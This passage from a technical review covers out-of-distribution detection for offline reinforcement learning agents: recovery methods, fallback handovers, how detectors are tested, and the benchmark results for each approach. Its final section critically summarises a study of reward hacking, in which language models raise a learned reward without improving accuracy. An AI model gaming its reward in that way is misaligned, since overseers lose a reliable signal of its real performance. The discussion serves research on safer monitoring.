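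Mao and colleagues added noise with a magnitude of 0.5 to the robots' actions for up to 40 steps. SCAS kept higher returns than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC on the four datasets they plotted. The OSR tests used noise with a magnitude of 0.001, so the losses in the two papers aren't comparable.

Mao and colleagues tested unfamiliar states more directly in a maze. They removed from the data every transition in a rectangle covering a quarter of the map, then started the agent at random points inside it. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to get out, compared with 37.7 for IQL, 50.6 for MOPO, 58.0 for TD3+BC, 63.8 for CQL and 84.7 for an agent that only imitated the data.

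This is good evidence for recovery in a simple task. However, the training noise had a standard deviation of only 0.003 and the rectangle measured 1.5 by 2.5, so the policy must have extrapolated its recovery behaviour from the edge across most of the rectangle. That can work when the way back is similar everywhere, but it may fail when a robot has to stand up before it can walk.

Mao and colleagues also reran OSR with its official code and published settings. On the Hopper data gathered during training, OSR scored 42.1, compared with 96.7 in the original paper. The OSR results therefore need independent confirmation.

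OSR and SCAS guide the policy toward particular recorded next states. DASP, introduced by Jiang, Jiang and Tan in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead lets the policy go to any region with enough data. It trains a variational autoencoder that predicts the next state and estimates its density in the dataset. DASP then gives the policy a bonus for actions that lead from noisy versions of recorded states to denser regions. The bonus is capped, so once density is sufficient, moving to more common states doesn't increase it.

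DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 datasets from simulated robots, compared with 76.3 for SCAS and 86.2 for a version of OSR with ten critics. In mazes, DASP scored 68.6 and SCAS scored 68.5. These averages measure ordinary performance rather than recovery. The density estimate comes from a neural network, which can assign a high density to a state that was not in its training data.

Without an alarm, none of these policies can signal to an operator that recovery is failing. A designer could add a detector that calls for help if the interval stays wide for several steps after a disturbance. The policy would then stay in control during brief disturbances and hand over to the fallback during longer ones.

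### Repeated and late handovers

Switching controllers can itself visibly change the picture, for example if the learned policy sets the rate at 2 megabits per second and GCC sets it at 1.2. RBWE makes 10,000 decisions in a ten-minute call, so even a false alarm rate of 1% per decision would produce about 100 false alarms.

Control can also cycle between the two controllers. GCC returns the call to familiar conditions, the critics' estimates agree again, and the learned policy takes over and brings the call back to the same unfamiliar state. A common remedy is to use separate thresholds for handing over and handing back control. For example, GCC might take over when U exceeds 0.4 and keep control until U has stayed below 0.3 for five seconds. This reduces switching, but it leaves the weaker controller in charge for longer after each false alarm.

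The fallback must also work from the state in which the alarm occurs. If engineers tested a lane-keeping controller only within half a metre of the lane's centre, they don't know what it will do at a metre and a half. A fallback that imitates the recorded drivers has no examples there either. The designer therefore has to test the fallback from states where alarms occur, preferably in simulation, as well as from ordinary starting points.

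A person may know better than any controller what to do, but needs time to react. At 100 km/h, an automatic brake can stop the car from the earlier example in about 56 metres. If a driver needs four seconds to look up and react, the car travels 111 metres before braking starts. With an alarm 100 metres before an obstacle, the automatic brake can stop the car in time, but the driver would reach the obstacle before braking.

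A detector that waits for the next state adds to this delay, while accumulated widths and UNISafe's safety value can give earlier warning. Intervening earlier takes control away from the policy more often. For cases where even the filter isn't reliable, Seo and colleagues recommend a further monitor that detects when the whole system's confidence has dropped.

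## Testing whether the detector works

A detector can wrongly flag familiar states or miss OOD states. A designer can measure the rate of false alarms on held-out data, because the dataset contains plenty of familiar states. Missed detections are harder to measure because the dataset contains few or no OOD states, so the designer has to create some by excluding some states from the training data, or use a simulator.

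### How many alarms are correct

The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on how common OOD states are, as in the earlier example with one OOD state in 1,000. Suppose that 1% of states are OOD instead, and that the detector again flags 90% of them and 5% of familiar states. In 10,000 states, the counts are:

| | OOD states | Familiar states |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 |
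| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

This problem is easy to miss on many test sets because half of their cases are OOD. Given 5,000 OOD states and 5,000 familiar ones, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. A designer should therefore recalculate precision for the share of OOD states expected in use.

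Both rates depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under it. AUC is useful for comparing scores before choosing a threshold, but it can hide large differences at the thresholds that matter. Suppose detector A scores half the OOD states above every familiar state and can't distinguish the other half from familiar ones, while detector B scores every OOD state above three quarters of the familiar states and below the rest. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a false alarm rate of 5%, A catches 52.5% of OOD states and B catches none.

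### Delay, coverage rate and return

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a problem and the alarm. It means little without a false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar episodes that trigger an alarm, because a detector that always raises an alarm has no delay. A designer should set the same false alarm rate for every detector before comparing their delays.

The coverage rate, which is how often the intervals contain the true value, tests the intervals. It should be measured separately for OOD states, because they are too rare to change the overall rate much. If coverage is 95% in familiar states but only 20% in OOD states, and 1% of states are OOD, overall coverage is still 94%.

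Noise makes single outcomes a poor test of a confidence interval for an average. In the braking example with 10,000 recorded stops, the interval for the average distance extends 4 centimetres either side of the estimate, while single stops scatter by 2 metres. Fewer than 2% of stops would fall inside the interval even if it were correct. The designer has to compare the interval with an average of many outcomes from the same state and action, or test a prediction interval instead. Testing a value interval against an average takes many complete runs of the policy from the same state, which usually requires a simulator.

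To test whether the detector helps, the designer can run the agent with the detector on and off, from the same starting states and with the same disturbances. A third set of runs should hand control to the fallback policy at random moments, as often as the detector does. If random handovers raise the return as much as the detector does, the fallback is better than the learned policy and the timing of the alarms adds nothing.

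### Why a high benchmark return is not enough

Researchers usually report the return of a policy that they trained with an uncertainty estimate, but the return is weak evidence of how well the estimate detects out-of-distribution states. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained MOPO on Hopper data that mixes mediocre and expert runs. The penalty was the largest variance that any network predicted, and MOPO scored 24.9 with the usual settings. They then searched for better settings, changing the number of networks, the weight of the penalty and the length of the simulated runs, and reached 105.8 with the same type of penalty.

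A policy can do well without an uncertainty estimate. Over 12 datasets, COMBO, which has no such estimate, averaged 64.1 in its own paper, while the tuned version of MOPO, which uses one, averaged 65.2.

Details of the code can affect results as much as the detector does. Lu and colleagues found that MOReL's released code has no HALT state, that its penalty for stopping appears to differ from the published one, and that it includes a minimum run length the paper doesn't mention. They conclude that MOReL's advantage over MOPO might come from its policy training or dynamics model instead of its pessimistic MDP.

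Standard benchmark runs start from ordinary states and have no gusts or other disturbances. A good policy may stay in states like those in the training data throughout, so its return is the same whether or not the detector works.

### A test that needs only recorded data

A designer without a simulator can make part of the dataset unfamiliar by hiding it from the ensemble:

1. Choose a group to hold out, such as every episode from one behavior policy, or every transition that starts or ends in some region.
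2. Divide the remaining episodes into training, calibration and test sets.
3. Train the ensemble and set the threshold on the calibration episodes.
4. Measure the false alarm rate on the familiar test episodes and the detection rate on the held-out group.
5. Compare the interval's width with the actual prediction error on each test and held-out transition.
6. Repeat with other groups.

For example, a designer could hide all stops from above 90 km/h. The straight line from the earlier example predicts 37 metres at 100 km/h, but the hidden stops at that speed would average about 56. If the interval around 37 is narrow, the detector misses this kind of error.

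Holding out a region gives clear labels if the region is far enough from the rest of the data. Holding out a behavior policy is closer to what happens when a new policy takes over, but the held-out policy's data may overlap with the training data. For example, if all drivers leave from the same car park, the held-out driver's first minute is familiar and shouldn't trigger an alarm. Comparing interval width with error avoids this labelling problem.

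Spearman's rank correlation is one way to compare interval widths with errors. It is 1 if wider intervals always have larger errors and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The more common Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For widths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and errors of 1, 2, 3 and 100, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.79. Those widths put the cases in the right order, which is enough for an alarm, but the last interval is far too narrow. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't establish the coverage rate.

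A dynamics ensemble can be tested on held-out transitions because each one records the true next state, though noise contributes to the measured error. Critics are harder to test because the rewards recorded after a state give one noisy sample of the behavior policy's return, not the learned policy's.

The hold-out test has other limits. The held-out states all come from behavior policies, so the test can't show how the detector responds to states that none of them reached, such as icy roads when all the data comes from dry ones. It also can't measure how much the alarms improve the return. The final ensemble trains on the held-out data too, so it differs slightly from the ensemble that the designer tested. Most importantly, training against the model may push a learned policy toward the model's errors, and the behavior policies that produced the held-out data weren't trained this way.

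### Interval width and true model error

Lu and colleagues measured how much this last limit matters. They trained dynamics ensembles on one D4RL dataset and tested them on datasets that other policies had produced with the same robot. This transfer protocol holds out data by behavior policy and needs no simulator.

In their model-exploitation protocol, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty and kept the five whose return the model overestimated most. They then ran these policies in the model. At every step, they loaded the model's state and the policy's action into the real simulator and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

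They tested six penalties. Four are familiar from MOPO, MOReL and the formula for total variance. The fifth draws a possible next state from one network's prediction and measures how much the networks differ in the log-likelihood they give it. The sixth measures the divergence between one network's predicted distribution and the combined prediction of the others. The table shows the rank correlation of each penalty with the squared prediction error, averaged over datasets:

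| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between predicted means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
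| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On HalfCheetah, the correlation for the ensemble standard deviation fell from 0.82 in transfer to 0.61 under exploitation. A designer who relied on the hold-out test alone would have overestimated the detector. The correlation didn't drop on Hopper, so the test isn't always too optimistic, but a designer can't tell from recorded data alone which case applies.

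The exploiting policies were trained without a penalty. A policy trained with one tends towards states where the model's error is large but the penalty is small, so the correlation between penalty and error could be even lower for that policy. Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

The ensemble standard deviation here includes both the noise the models predict and the disagreement between them. These simulated robots move deterministically, which probably explains why MOPO's penalty did almost as well as the others. The ranking may change where outcomes are random.

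The number of networks also affects the threshold. Penalties that take a maximum across the ensemble grow as networks are added, while the ensemble standard deviation stays fairly stable. Adding networks improved the correlation in some settings and worsened it in others. A designer who adds networks should therefore recalibrate the threshold and repeat the test.

### Model error and distance from the data

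Errors along a simulated run usually come as short spikes, after which the model can return to accurate predictions. To test whether the penalties could detect these spikes, Lu and colleagues labelled the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors as OOD events. They repeated the test with labels based on distance from the nearest recorded state-action pair.

They report AUC and average precision, which averages the share of correct alarms as the threshold falls and more events are caught. A random score has an average precision equal to the share of OOD events. The results for the ensemble standard deviation were:

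| Share labelled OOD | AUC, model error | Average precision, model error | AUC, distance | Average precision, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

As the events get rarer, AUC rises but average precision falls by more than half. This is the same base-rate effect as in the example with 585 alarms.

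The ensemble standard deviation also identified large errors better than it identified large distances from the recorded data, though the difference in AUC was small for the most extreme 1%. Error doesn't always increase with distance. In one simulated Hopper run, the model made a large error close to the recorded data and, at another point, predicted accurately far from it.

If the alarm is meant to warn of bad predictions, it should track prediction error. Having no nearby data is harmless when the model generalizes correctly, and an alarm there would trigger the fallback unnecessarily. Lu and colleagues suggest that policies may even benefit from training on accurate simulated transitions outside the data.

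But the ensemble's members can also agree far from the data because of feature collapse, which Lu and colleagues point to as a possible cause. In feature collapse, a network gives inputs that are far apart nearly the same internal representation, so the ensemble treats an unfamiliar state like a familiar one even if the two behave differently. In these experiments the simulator could confirm which predictions were accurate, but a designer with only offline data can't check this.

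An accurate dynamics model doesn't make the policy reliable. Suppose the dynamics models can predict the car's motion a metre and a half from the centre of the lane, but the policy has never trained at that position. The models' predictions agree, so the detector raises no alarm, even though the policy may steer badly. Low uncertainty there is correct if the agent plans with the dynamics model, but it is a fault if the agent uses a fixed policy, in which case the designer should add a measure of distance from the training data.

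### Nearest neighbours

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measures that distance directly. Its score for a state-action pair is the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the distance to the pair's k-th nearest neighbour in the dataset. To speed up the search, a random neural network first reduces each pair to fewer than ten numbers. The network's layers can stretch or shrink distances only within limits, so pairs that are far apart should stay far apart.

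Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual alternatives aren't designed to measure how familiar a state is. UBOOD uses one of them, Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. When that network predicts Q-values, its training targets keep changing, which adds noise to the estimate. Ensembles are trained to predict accurately, and their internal features need not preserve distances.

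The DARL paper compares uncertainty estimates on a one-dimensional task in which the recorded actions cluster around +1 and −1. Dropout gave similar uncertainty almost everywhere. The ensemble detected OOD states but not OOD actions, and a variational autoencoder did not detect the gap between the two clusters. DARL's score was low near the data and high elsewhere. The case against ensembles is therefore weaker for OOD states than for OOD actions.

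In a test on Hopper that also varied only the actions, Zhang and colleagues added noise of different sizes to recorded actions. DARL's score responded clearly at a noise scale of 0.1, but the ensemble's did not. It's unclear whether an alarm is useful at that scale, because a model may still predict the result of such a small change accurately.

DARL also did well on two standard anomaly-detection datasets. On KDDCUP, it detected nearly 100% of anomalies, and 98% of its alarms were correct. On Thyroid, it detected 89% of anomalies, but only 61% of its alarms were correct. A rival method, GOAD, had a slightly better combined score on Thyroid.

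Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that their score estimates the elliptical width, but the road example shows that the two can differ. The half-dry, half-wet road has a smaller elliptical width than the dry and wet roads in the data, so the width doesn't identify it as out-of-distribution. The nearest-neighbour distance does, because it is 0.71 for this road and zero for the recorded roads.

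This kind of score suits tasks with a moderate number of meaningful measurements and data that forms several clusters. The score depends on how the designer scales each measurement, and an irrelevant measurement counts as much as an important one. The agent also needs the dataset, or its reduced version, during deployment.

### Mahalanobis distance

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, need only a few summary statistics. They take the features f(s) from the last hidden layer of a trained policy network and reduce them to 50 numbers. For each action c, they compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in states where the policy chooses that action. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

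M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. It resembles the elliptical width, but it uses Σ, which is an average over the data, while the width uses Λ, which is a sum. Doubling the dataset with similar states therefore narrows the elliptical width but leaves the Mahalanobis distance about the same. So the distance measures how unusual a state is, not how much the agent could have learned about it.

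If each group's features follow a normal distribution, the distance to a state's own group follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold without calibration. For 50 features and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is about 67.5. The paper claims the same distribution for the minimum distance over all groups, but that minimum can't exceed the distance to the state's own group, so the false alarm rate would be at most 5% under the normality assumption.

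The tests used Atari agents that had learned by live play, and half of the test states were anomalous, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The robust version in the table estimates μ and Σ from the most tightly clustered part of the data:

| Game and anomaly | Ordinary distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, frames from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Enduro, mild random noise | 50.5% | 86.7% |
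| Enduro, strong adversarial changes | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| FishingDerby, frames from Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Asterix, frames from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |

The ordinary distance often failed to detect frames from a different game. A policy network learns features for choosing actions, and these can discard the information needed to detect a strange image. The robust version usually did much better but still failed on some pairs of games.

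On Enduro, the robust version scored the same 95.9% on five of the six anomalies. It probably caught every anomaly in those tests but also flagged about 8% of familiar states, more than the nominal 5%. A designer should therefore calibrate the threshold on held-out data instead of relying on the chi-squared formula.

The method suits an existing policy with few actions, because it adds little computation and stores no dataset. It is a poor choice if the features for one action form several separate clusters, since with a single mean and covariance, points in the gaps between clusters would be classified as familiar.

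### Reconstruction with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can represent such clusters. It learns to remove noise from data, and it should restore familiar inputs more accurately than unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a method called DOSER, which adds random noise to an input, removes it in one step, and scores the input by its distance from the restored version. One model scores actions given the state, and another scores states.

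During training, DOSER uses the scores to decide which OOD actions to penalize. It predicts the state each one would lead to. If that state is unfamiliar, or worth less than the state that the best familiar action leads to, DOSER lowers the action's value. Otherwise it gives the action a bonus. Most of the detection results therefore concern actions, but a designer could apply the state model to the current state during deployment.

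Wang and colleagues compared the scores in a one-dimensional navigation task, where maps of the diffusion score separated recorded from unrecorded pairs more clearly than maps based on dropout, an ensemble of dynamics models or a variational autoencoder. They attribute the ensemble's errors to its failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A simpler explanation may be that the ensemble's models agreed outside the data because their predictions there were correct. In a task like this, the next position is presumably the current position plus the step, which a network can learn from little data.

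On nine D4RL datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, compared with 93.0 for A2PR, the best earlier method in the comparison. A version of DOSER that penalized every OOD action equally averaged 91.6. These returns show that the detection score can support good training, but they don't measure its detection rate.

DOSER sets its thresholds at a percentile of the errors on its training data, not on held-out data, so its false alarm rate may be higher than intended. Wang and colleagues found that narrow datasets needed a lower percentile than varied ones.

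A diffusion score suits data with a complicated shape, if the designer has the resources to train another model. Like the other two familiarity scores, it doesn't measure how wrong the agent's estimates are. An ensemble is better when the designer mainly wants to predict errors.

### Anomalies that persist over time

Every score so far is computed from a single state or transition, so it can miss a small problem that persists, such as dust on a camera lens that shifts many readings in the same direction. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier benchmarks neglected such cases because they used noise that was independent at each step or a fixed change such as different gravity.

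One study trained agents in simulators where the noise was independent at each time step. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise began to depend on its own earlier values, while its overall level stayed the same. The leading detector, PEDM, compares each next state with the predictions of a dynamics ensemble. In the simplest test, a stream of noise with no task, PEDM's AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance. Its AUC averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the true state. The main exception was a simulated arm called Reacher, where PEDM averaged 0.84 on one type of observation noise.

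The DEXTER detector computes statistics over windows of ten steps, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and scores them with isolation forests. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if few splits separate it from the rest. In the simplest test, DEXTER's AUC was 0.89 for noise related to the previous step and 0.83 for noise related to the step two steps earlier.

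An extension, DEXTER+C, accumulates evidence with a method called CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

The detector adds up how far each anomaly score is above the average on familiar data, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If every score is 0.1 above average, a threshold of 2 triggers an alarm after 21 steps, while a detector that needs a single score 0.5 above average would never react. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar episodes would trigger an alarm. In the simplest test, DEXTER+C took about 20 steps to react to noise that was correlated from one step to the next. PEDM with the same accumulation was recorded as taking 200 steps, the value used for an episode with no alarm.

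PEDM was much better at detecting severe, sudden changes. When a strong outside force acted on CartPole, PEDM had an AUC of 1.0 and a delay of 1.1 steps, compared with 0.56 and 200 steps for DEXTER. Delay needs its own measurement because a detector can have a higher AUC and still be slower. With a minor, constant offset to CartPole's actions, PEDM had an AUC of 0.82 against DEXTER's 0.76, but its accumulated version took 200 steps to detect the change, while DEXTER's took 44. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

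Interval width can miss small, persistent shifts, as can PEDM, which measures prediction error after each step. If dust shifts every sensor reading slightly but keeps it within the familiar range, the interval stays narrow because the ensemble was trained on similar readings. Accumulating the widths with CUSUM helps if they stay slightly raised for a long time. If they don't rise at all, the detector needs the recent history as an input.

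### When the policy keeps learning

A detector that passes its tests may stop working if the policy trains further. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, studied a related problem in language models that solve maths questions. They first trained three versions of a model on recorded preferences between answers, varying the strength of a constraint that keeps the model close to a reference model. Each version then trained further on new answers, with rewards from an ensemble of three learned reward models. Such training can cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises without a matching improvement in the true goal, here the share of correct answers.

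The measured damage from reward hacking rose as offline training became more conservative, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The reward models also disagreed more, with their average spread rising from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, even though the more conservative models' answers were closer to the reward models' training data.

This is weak evidence. Three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so they can't support the paper's claim of p < 0.05. The damage measure counts only moments when the learned reward has grown more than the true one, relative to their starting values, but for most of the training the learned reward had grown less. In the least conservative run, the difference reached about minus three million, probably because a starting accuracy of zero made the divisor tiny. The paper's explanation, that a stronger constraint makes answers less varied, is also doubtful,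 because its own proof leads to the opposite conclusion and the measured variety hardly changed.

The study has limited relevance to interval-based detection because it defines conservatism as closeness to a reference model rather than as a lower confidence bound, and because the damage occurred during new training, which a purely offline agent doesn't do. Disagreement and distance moved in opposite directions, which fits the finding of Lu and colleagues that they measure different things, but three data points add little support. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, its new policy will visit different states, so the designer should recalibrate the threshold and repeat the tests after each update.
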